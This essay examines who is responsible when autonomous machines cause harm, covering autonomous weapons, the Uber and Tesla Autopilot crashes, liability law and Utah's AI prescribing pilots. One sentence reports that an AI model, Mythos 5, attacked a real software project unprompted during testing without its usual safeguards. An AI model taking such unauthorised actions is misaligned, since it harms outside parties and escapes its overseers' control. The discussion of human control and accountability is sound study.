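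Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, calls an autonomous weapon a sophisticated tool and places most of the responsibility on commanders. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with other soldiers, raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had told a mental health team that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had said something similar to his battalion commander, but his officers kept him on duty. Schieman thinks they were to blame for keeping him there, that their blame does not reduce Green's, and that they would have been negligent even if Green had never killed anyone. Similarly, an officer is to blame for using a weapon if she should know that it cannot recognise a surrender.

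Navies have faced a simpler version of the problem. In the late 1970s the US Navy introduced Captor, a mine that detected Soviet submarines by sound and launched a torpedo at them. It could make mistakes, so commanders had to choose where and when to lay it and keep it away from civilian ships where possible. Schieman thinks that limits on place, time and type of target could keep commanders responsible for newer weapons too.

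Green's officers ignored clear warnings, and a commander who laid Captor in a busy shipping lane would have been careless. It is harder to see why we should blame a commander who tested her weapon, set sensible limits and was unlucky. Sparrow objects that blaming her would be unfair. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. That may justify holding commanders to a very high standard of care. But a commander who meets that standard has done nothing wrong, and holding her responsible for the harm anyway would be closer to strict liability than to moral blame.

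### Accepting the blame in advance

Holding a commander responsible for what autonomous weapons do might be less unfair if she had agreed to it. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept Sparrow's claims about programmers and machines, and agree that it would be unfair simply to assign responsibility to a commander. They suggest that a senior person, such as a general or a president, could sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapons do. Signing would be a condition of holding the office, in exchange for its power and prestige. The weapons should not be used if nobody is willing to sign.

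The proposal has precedents. A ship's captain may have to take the blame for what the crew does, even if nothing the captain did clearly caused it, and captains know this when they accept the post. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, but think informed consent makes it fair. The proposal would also give the signatory a strong reason to find out how the weapons behave before using them.

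Consent can create duties. If I guarantee a friend's loan, I owe the bank money when he fails to pay, although I did nothing wrong. But signing a form cannot make me guilty of his future crimes. If he robs the bank, a judge who sent me to prison in his place would be punishing an innocent person, even though I had volunteered. Similarly, a president who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do can take on a duty to explain what happened, apologise and resign. Whether she also deserves blame still depends on whether it was wrong to use the weapons. The person most willing to accept this responsibility may also be the one who worries least about what the weapons might do.

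### Failures that nobody could reasonably have prevented

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for a harm when everyone has been careful, and argue that this is normal in engineering. Every bridge has to meet a standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If someone drives a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge with a five-tonne limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years washes the bridge away, there may be nobody to blame, because making it strong enough would have cost money that could do more good elsewhere.

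They treat medicines in a similar way. Suppose the safety standard for an anti-malarial drug allows it to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, and that this is reasonable given how many people the drug protects. A patient who hallucinates may be entitled to compensation from the company that sells the drug, but the company has done nothing blameworthy if the drug meets the standard.

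For weapons, the question is whether any standard short of perfection could be acceptable, since the civilians who might die have not agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller explain what a fair distribution of risk requires by comparing policies for a population of 20 million. They take two of these policies from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
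| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than halving it, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if the government had done nothing, and they could reasonably object to that. Nobody has the same complaint about the last policy, which makes everyone safer, though some more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like this if they removed the risk to one side's soldiers and reduced the risk to the other side's civilians.

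They therefore require that the weapons endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. A weapon that meets both conditions may still kill some civilians without anyone being to blame. This is the most convincing of the replies because it does not require a culprit for every death. But the comparison is very hard to make in a war, where nobody can collect injury statistics as easily as on city streets, so an army that claims to meet the conditions may be wrong.

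### Gaps that may not need filling

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks that machines don't create a gap in responsibility. If we can trace a harm to a person, we can hold that person responsible. If we can't, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame. Tigard also thinks our existing practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology and might even extend to some machines.

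This is a useful warning against inventing a culprit, but a responsibility gap can matter even when nobody deserves blame. If an air force replaced all its pilots with machines, Tigard might be right that nobody was to blame for a particular bombing. But the machines would not be restrained by the fear of a trial, as the pilots were. Unless something else restrained them, soldiers who tried to surrender would be in more danger than before.

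Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is thinking of tragic choices, such as when a doctor can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old and will fail one of them. Danaher says people can cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, leaving it to somebody else, or making it and living with the consequences. Leaving it to another person just moves the burden, but a machine can make the choice without suffering for it.

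He claims only that this is sometimes good. His argument would not excuse bombing surrendering soldiers, because that is a crime rather than a tragic choice. Even in a hospital, somebody has to decide whether the machine should favour younger patients or those most likely to survive, and that decision may be just as tragic as the doctor's. There is some value in sparing doctors from making the choice again for every patient. But if people are as keen to hand over difficult decisions as Hüholt and Szech's experiments suggest, they may also call a choice tragic when they merely find it unpleasant.

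### Blame, compensation, explanation and prevention

The word "responsibility" covers several things that victims may want, and there can be a gap in one without a gap in the others. Danaher describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that lists five kinds of gap, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four. For most practical purposes, it is enough to separate blame, compensation, explanation and prevention.

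Another of Matthias's examples shows the difference. A program diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, so it gives more false alarms. Suppose it tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, and she gives up her job before anyone discovers the mistake.

| What she may want | Whether someone can provide it if nobody was at fault |
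|---|---|
| Someone to blame | No |
| Compensation for her losses | Yes, an insurer or a public fund can pay |
| An explanation | Yes, at least of why the clinic used the program and how often it gives false alarms |
| Prevention of further mistakes | Yes, the clinic and the manufacturer can track errors and correct the program |

Matthias notes that society uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. An explanation may be harder to provide than compensation if nobody understands why the program made the mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) argues that people who use AI owe explanations to those it affects. On that view, a clinic should not use a program if the clinic could tell patients nothing useful about the program's mistakes.

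Providing compensation, an explanation, a safer program or someone to blame does not provide the other three. Compensation, for example, does not make the program safer. Champagne and Tonkens point out that correcting a weapon after a massacre might prevent another one, but nobody would answer for the first. A hospital could dismiss the nurse who was on duty, giving everyone somebody to blame, but pay nothing, explain nothing and keep using the same program. Most patients would be better off with compensation, an explanation and a safer program, even if nobody was blamed.

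### Weapons and other machines

Matthias's argument applies to any machine that keeps learning while people use it, and none of his main examples is a weapon. Sparrow's argument is narrower because its first premise is about just wars. In war, governments authorise people to kill deliberately, and there is good reason to insist that somebody is responsible for how they use that power. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) would prohibit weapons that work without any human oversight, but might allow some that a person supervises, under strict conditions.

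We do not usually make the same demand when people drive. The driver in Johnson's example, who had a heart attack, may not have been to blame for her crash, but nobody concludes that people should stop driving. Suppose human drivers in some city kill 100 people a year, with a driver to blame for 90 of the deaths, and driverless cars would kill 20, with nobody to blame. Deaths for which nobody is to blame would rise from 10 to 20, but 80 fewer people would die. Anyone who rejects the cars because nobody would be to blame must think that having someone to blame is worth 80 lives.

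Some of Sparrow's reasons also apply outside war. The family of a child killed by a driverless car is as entitled to know why as the family of a dead soldier. His central example, in which a machine knowingly does something that nobody ordered, also applies to machines that aren't weapons. Mythos 5, for example, attacked a real software project without being told to. But people had chosen to test it with internet access and without its usual safeguards, and they could explain those choices whether or not they were to blame for the attack.

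## Assigning responsibility to people and companies

When a machine cannot be responsible for the harm it does, people can decide in advance who will be. Engineers can keep somebody in control of the machine, and legislators can make somebody liable. Under either arrangement, the blame can fall on a person who had little power to prevent the harm.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should stay in control of decisions to use force but had no detailed account of what this required. Having a person take part in the decision is not enough, because someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on has no information that would let them decide differently.

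Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied an account by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. They treat a machine and the people around it as a single mechanism for making decisions, and argue that it is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on.
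- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and that other people may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

A system can give the right answers by relying on irrelevant features. Researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and it did this very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon that identified enemy soldiers by a similar coincidence might do well in trials even though its choice of targets did not depend on the commander's reason for attacking them.

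The reasons do not have to be those of the person using the machine. A car that keeps to the speed limit when its owner is in a hurry may be tracking the reasons of the legislators who set the limit. The reasons also do not have to be good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the weapon is under her control. She is then plainly guilty of an unlawful attack.

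Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as it does to the decision of Hart's captain to drink. With a machine, a designer may have made that earlier decision. The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate it. There is still a responsibility gap, because each group meets only one part of the condition.

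Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, but their formal definition of this condition requires only understanding. An organisation could exploit that wording by appointing a well-informed employee to be responsible for a machine that the employee has no power to change or stop.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb the blame when those systems fail, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it.

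One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

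Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying without automation. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Certification required only that the autopilot hand over control with enough warning, so it had officially worked, and by that standard only the crew could have failed.

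Elish does not deny that the pilots made the fatal error, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. But she objects that it leaves people to watch a machine for hours and then take over in an emergency, which they do badly.

She also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and by the time the story became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

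The term "moral crumple zone" can easily be applied to any operator who is blamed, and Elish gives no measure of how much blame is too much. The fairest test compares the blame a person receives with what that person knew and could have done.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Elish recounts that within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

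The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movements that it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

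The software identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Elish cites a report that Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in time.

The Board found that the probable cause was that Vasquez failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks badly, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The Board criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

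Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. By the time she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, Uber had sold its self-driving division. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

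Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime over the crash, but she deserved only some of the blame. She had a working brake pedal, and the Board thought that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, she did not have to make sense of contradictory warnings. But a company that hires many people to watch a machine that rarely needs them can expect some of them to look away, even if it cannot predict which ones. Uber's managers were in the best position to plan for this, and they removed the second person and the emergency braking that might have compensated for an inattentive driver.

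### The Benavides verdict

Another crash involving a distracted driver ended differently for the company. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a set of features that steer the car and control its speed while the driver watches the road. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, above the 45 that Autopilot allowed there. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

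The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what each side accepted before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this road.

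In three months McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

McGee admitted that driving safely was his job. According to Stempel (2025), the judge ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon had not bought the car or agreed to its terms, so a warning in its manual could have protected her only if the driver followed it.

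In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports the jury's valuation of the losses, from which each party's share can be calculated.

| | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
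| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the victims, so he did not pay according to this table, and few motorists could pay $86 million. Dividing the fault can leave victims with less money, because if one party at fault cannot pay, the others do not necessarily make up the difference.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

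The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), it and three other trade groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers had said the Tesla should have had three more features: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The trade groups reply that none of these was standard at the time, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. They add that punishing a company for leaving out new safety features will discourage companies from developing any.

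The point about false alarms is good, because a car that brakes for nothing is also dangerous. The argument is weaker against limiting where drivers could use Autopilot, because Tesla had said the steering feature was unsuitable for such roads. But a limit might not have saved Benavides Leon. The victims' own experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot.

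### Tracking and tracing in McGee's car

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions help to explain what was wrong with the arrangement. A driving system should track the traffic rules and the safety of people nearby. McGee's car detected the stop sign but relied on him to stop, so the car and driver together could respond to the sign only while he was watching the road. His 23 strikeouts were strong evidence that he often wasn't watching it.

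Tesla could have improved tracking without making the software more capable, by restricting the steering feature to highways. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can stay in control of a limited machine by keeping it out of situations it cannot handle, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes.

The tracing condition is harder to judge. McGee knew that he was responsible, but he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla's engineers presumably knew that it might not, but the company maintained that the driver was responsible for what happened. This closely resembles the example of the commanders and the programmers, and on a strict reading, perhaps nobody met the condition.

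On a looser reading, several people met the tracing condition, because it requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand. McGee could have read the manual, and the engineers could have realised that people would blame them. But almost any competent adult could meet that standard. To be useful, the condition has to require that a particular person actually knows the machine's limits, accepts responsibility for them and has the power to act.

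### Who pays, who explains and who can be punished

The law can make somebody pay without proof that anyone behaved badly. The table compares five ways of dealing with harm from machines, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Who pays | Who must explain | Who can be punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | In force in most countries | The careless person or company, often through an insurer | The defendant, if the case reaches court | The careless party, through criminal charges or, in some countries, punitive damages |
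| Strict product liability | In force in the US and the EU | The maker of a defective product | The maker, if the case reaches court | Nobody, unless there was also misconduct |
| No-fault insurance | In force in New Zealand since 1974 | A public fund | Nobody, as far as compensation is concerned | Nobody through the fund, but prosecutors can still bring charges |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer or, if it is outside the EU, usually the importer | The manufacturer, if a court orders it to disclose evidence | Nobody under the directive itself |
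| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with an earlier insurance law | Passed in May 2024, but the self-driving regime still depends on further regulations | The vehicle's insurer, which can then claim from whoever was at fault | The authorised company | The company, and managers who hide safety problems |

Under a fault rule, the victim has to show that somebody was careless. This can be very hard when many people contributed to a machine and the victim cannot see how it works. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it (Medsker and Virmani, *The accountability vacuum*, 2026).

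A trial can reveal what a company knew, but most cases never reach one. When a family settles, it gets money, but the public may never learn what went wrong. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a driver who died when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire engine. The terms are confidential, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. In Florida, one way is to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That is close to asking whether the company should have done better, so strict liability can differ little from liability for fault. Strict liability also leaves out people harmed by machines that work as well as anyone could expect. For example, a good cancer-screening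 program that gives a healthy woman a false alarm may not be defective.

No-fault insurance covers more of these victims. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment and part of the lost earnings of people injured in accidents, whoever caused them. In return, people generally cannot sue for compensation for injuries the scheme covers. The money comes from taxes and from levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners. Victims get paid sooner and more reliably than they would through the courts. But a company whose machine injures someone pays little or nothing extra, so it has less reason to make the machine safer.

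The revised EU directive counts software, including AI, as a product. A court may take into account a product's ability to go on learning after its sale, so the maker of Matthias's office lift could not avoid liability simply by saying that the lift learned its faulty behaviour later. If the technology is so complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the case, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, so long as this is likely. If a manufacturer refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

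Liability under the directive is not completely strict, because by default a manufacturer can escape it by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products, so courts will apply both for years.

### Britain's authorised companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company has to get authorisation for it and take responsibility for how it drives. This requirement resembles List's idea of licensing powerful companies. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat commits no offence. The regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the problem or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can go to prison if the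 company gives false safety information or withholds it.

Under a 2018 insurance law, if a self-driving car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An insurer is much better able than an injured pedestrian to fight a technical case against a large company. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

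The Act could still create a moral crumple zone when the car prompts a person to take over. Someone who has legally been watching a film may have to understand a dangerous situation quickly, and will be responsible for the driving once the handover period ends. The Act is meant to prevent this by requiring the car to give people enough time to prepare. Whether this works will depend on how much time the regulator thinks they need, and research on pilots suggests that the regulator should allow plenty.

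The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. McGee might have better understood what his car could do if Florida had had such a rule.

### Whether liability without fault changes who is to blame

One objection to strict liability and no-fault insurance is that they compensate victims but do not change who is morally responsible. Like the maker of the anti-malarial drug, a company can owe compensation without being to blame, and a reckless company is still to blame after it pays. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. A law that decides who pays does not give the payer that knowledge or intention.

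The objection is right about any single accident, but liability also affects what companies do before the next one. Suppose a company's driverless cars injure 100 people a year, and under strict liability it must pay £1 million for each injury, whether or not it was careless. A software change costing £20 million a year would prevent 30 of the injuries, saving the company £10 million a year overall. The company therefore has a reason to find out what causes the injuries and fix it. Strict liability does not create blame for the first injuries, but it can lead the company to discover their cause. If the company then does nothing, it is to blame for later injuries because it can no longer plead ignorance.

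If the same change cost £40 million, the company would save £10 million by leaving the cars unchanged and compensating 30 people a year. Limiting its spending in this way may be reasonable, since the money might save more lives elsewhere, or it may be callous. The company pays full compensation in either case, so we can't use the payment to judge which it is.

The British Act answers the objection better than compensation alone does, because it gives people duties. Before any accident, it makes a particular company responsible for the car's driving and requires that company to report safety problems honestly. We can then blame a manager who conceals a fault for breaking a duty, even if nobody foresaw the particular crash. Legislators cannot make an innocent person guilty after a crash, but they can create duties beforehand that people would be guilty of neglecting.

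Assigning responsibility works only if the duty falls on people who care about the consequences of breaking it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that accountability depends on people responding to penalties, which they do because they can suffer and value things such as their freedom and their jobs. They are writing about government offices, where they worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears. They think these result from how people design the technology and the institution, not from AI as such, and that it is negligent to design an institution that allows them. If they are right, an official who sets up such an institution is to blame even before it harms anyone.

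## Deciding whether to permit the machine

Officials can refuse to permit a machine until somebody can answer for what it does. List thinks the law should require this in high-stakes settings, allowing autonomous AI there only if the AI itself is fit to be held responsible or its responsibility passes fully to legal representatives. He leaves each society to decide which settings count as high-stakes, but his examples come from transport, medicine, finance and war.

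List wants to stop people from delegating a risky decision to a machine and then escaping liability by saying "the algorithm did it". The machine or its representatives might therefore need assets or insurance to pay fines and compensate victims.

### Moral agency as a legal condition

List describes two ways to build moral judgement into a machine. Engineers could program it with moral constraints, which are easier to check in advance but very hard to write. Or they could train it on examples of good decisions, which might bring it closer to human judgement but would make it harder to verify before use. He also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which, like a flight recorder, would record a machine's sensor data and internal state. Investigators could use it after any accident, whether or not the machine was a moral agent.

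Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, replies that requiring AI to be moral asks too much. Engineers may never build moral AI, and in the meantime doctors misdiagnose some patients and injure others. Software that made fewer mistakes would be worth having even if it had no morals, and regulators could check its performance and take it off the market if it became dangerous.

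Suppose that doctors at a hospital misdiagnose 500 of its 10,000 patients each year, and that software would misdiagnose 300. If the hospital had to wait five years for a version with moral agency, it would misdiagnose 1,000 more patients than if it used the current software now. The wait would do little for patients, because the ability to judge right and wrong does not help anyone read a scan.

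This is a strong argument against requiring moral agency, but List would also permit the software if somebody else took on its responsibility. Da Silva therefore needs to show that this alternative is bad too.

List suggests strict liability for owners or operators as a backup, but Da Silva argues that it is unfair to fill a responsibility gap by picking someone who is not fully responsible. He adds that nobody controls a continually learning medical program the way a board controls a company. Directors have also agreed to take legal responsibility for their company, whereas nobody had yet done this for AI. He would rather compensate patients through no-fault insurance.

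The objection is right that a signature cannot transfer blame, but a company can take on duties to pay, explain and correct mistakes. It is not obviously unfair to ask this of a company that profits from the software and can include the cost of insurance in its price. Da Silva expects this reply, and says that we would then be applying ordinary corporate responsibility, with no need for a special rule about AI. He may be right, but a patient has little reason to care whether the duties come from ordinary corporate responsibility or from a special rule.

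Strict liability can also discourage a hospital from using the safer option. Suppose doctors would make 500 misdiagnoses a year, 100 of them careless, while software would make 300, and each misdiagnosis costs the patient £20,000. If the hospital pays only for careless mistakes by doctors but for every mistake by software, the doctors cost it £2 million a year in compensation and the software costs £6 million, although the software harms 200 fewer people. A no-fault scheme could solve this problem by covering every mistake, whether made by doctors or software, and charging the hospital for each one. The doctors would then cost it £10 million a year and the software still £6 million.

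Da Silva says that a single example, such as medicine, is enough to show that List's condition should not apply to every high-stakes setting. The example leaves open whether the condition should apply to weapons, where insurance would not give families the explanation that Sparrow thinks they are owed.

A machine could also meet List's condition and still be a bad choice. A well-insured company may sell software that performs worse than a doctor, so a regulator has to consider performance as well as responsibility.

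### Six questions for whoever decides

The table lists six questions to ask about a machine, with example answers that favour permitting it and others that favour limiting or refusing it.

| Question | Favours permission | Favours limits or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| How grave is the possible harm, and can anyone reverse it? | A rash that clears up | A death |
| How much moral discretion does the task contain? | Choosing from a short list of treatments | Deciding whether destroying a target is worth the civilian lives it may cost |
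| How strong is the comparison with people? | A trial, or a long record in the same conditions | The maker's own figures, or a record from different conditions |
| Did the people at risk consent? | Yes, and they had a reasonable alternative | No, or they had no real choice |
| Who can intervene? | Someone with the time, information and authority to prevent the harm | Someone who only finds out afterwards, or has too many decisions to check |
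| Who answers? | A named person or company with duties to pay, explain and correct | Nobody, or an employee with no power over the machine |

Some of the answers affect how much the others matter, so they can't simply be counted on each side. The worse the possible harm, the more evidence we need. A hundred cases without a serious mistake may be enough if the worst mistake causes a rash, but they are far too few if it kills someone. A machine that makes serious mistakes 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without one, so a record of 100 such cases lets us be only about 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.6%, we would need about 500 cases without a serious mistake, and for 1 in 10,000 we would need about 30,000.

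The more moral discretion a machine has, the more it matters that it is not a moral agent. Discretion can also make the machine's performance harder to test. We can check whether it has recognised a tank, but people may disagree about how many civilian deaths would be too many, so there may be no agreed answer to score the machine against.

Consent counts only for the person who gives it. For everyone else, the machine should reduce total injuries and, as Simpson and Müller's comparison of risks suggests, should not make some people safer by putting others in more danger.

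A regulator can often change the last two answers. If nobody can intervene in time, the regulator can require a person to approve each decision, and if nobody is responsible for the machine, the regulator can require a company to take responsibility before granting a licence.

A reasonable rule is to refuse permission if the machine does worse than whoever would otherwise do the job, or if nobody will be accountable for it. If the machine could cause grave harm and the evidence for its safety is thin, it may advise, but a person with enough time to disagree should make each decision. If the possible harm is minor and reversible, or the evidence is very good, the machine can decide within set limits while people check the results. The regulator can widen those limits as the evidence improves and should narrow them if the evidence gets worse.

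### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system made by Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system uses clinical data and pictures of the patient's face to choose from treatments approved in advance. It offers only topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

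Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the patient. Utah therefore entrusts the AI with patients only from the second stage, which covers 500 patients. In that stage, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews only a sample each week.

The possible harm is mostly minor. The wrong cream may irritate someone's skin, but they can stop using it. Treating a more serious condition as acne would be worse. The AI has little moral discretion in this task because it cannot invent a treatment, but recognising when someone needs a doctor is important.

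The evidence is weaker. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure does not show whether the other recommendations were dangerous, how often two clinicians would agree with each other, or whether the patients' skin improved.

Another reason for caution is that a company's figure from before a pilot may be a poor guide to what reviewers will find during it. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the company's data showed its AI matching doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the company's physicians agreed with 91%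 of those recommendations, so they disagreed with a renewal in six or seven of every 100 cases. The 99% and 91% figures measure different things, and the sample was small, so we cannot conclude that the AI got worse.

Nolla's patients choose to sign up, at a starting price of $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Their consent means less if they cannot get an appointment with a doctor, but patients in that position may also have the most to gain, because they may otherwise get no treatment.

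A physician can easily intervene when approving each prescription, but much less easily when reviewing weekly samples. Suppose the AI makes one serious mistake a week and the physician reviews a random tenth of its prescriptions. The physician would take ten weeks, on average, to come across one of the mistakes. Patients will notice a rash sooner, but they may not notice that the AI has missed something more serious.

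Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring the system, and the company's terms of service may not limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. This is close to what List wants, and it answers Da Silva's complaint that nobody has agreed to take responsibility for AI.

A patient may still have trouble getting compensation. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out whether Doctronic is responsible for mistakes as a prescribing doctor would be. Another law professor, Sara Gerke, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot began.

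In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked state officials to immediately suspend the earlier pilot of Doctronic's AI. The officials refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend the pilot at once, but it does not address what should happen when physicians no longer review every renewal. The officials also wrote that the AI must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and that they could change or cancel the pilot.

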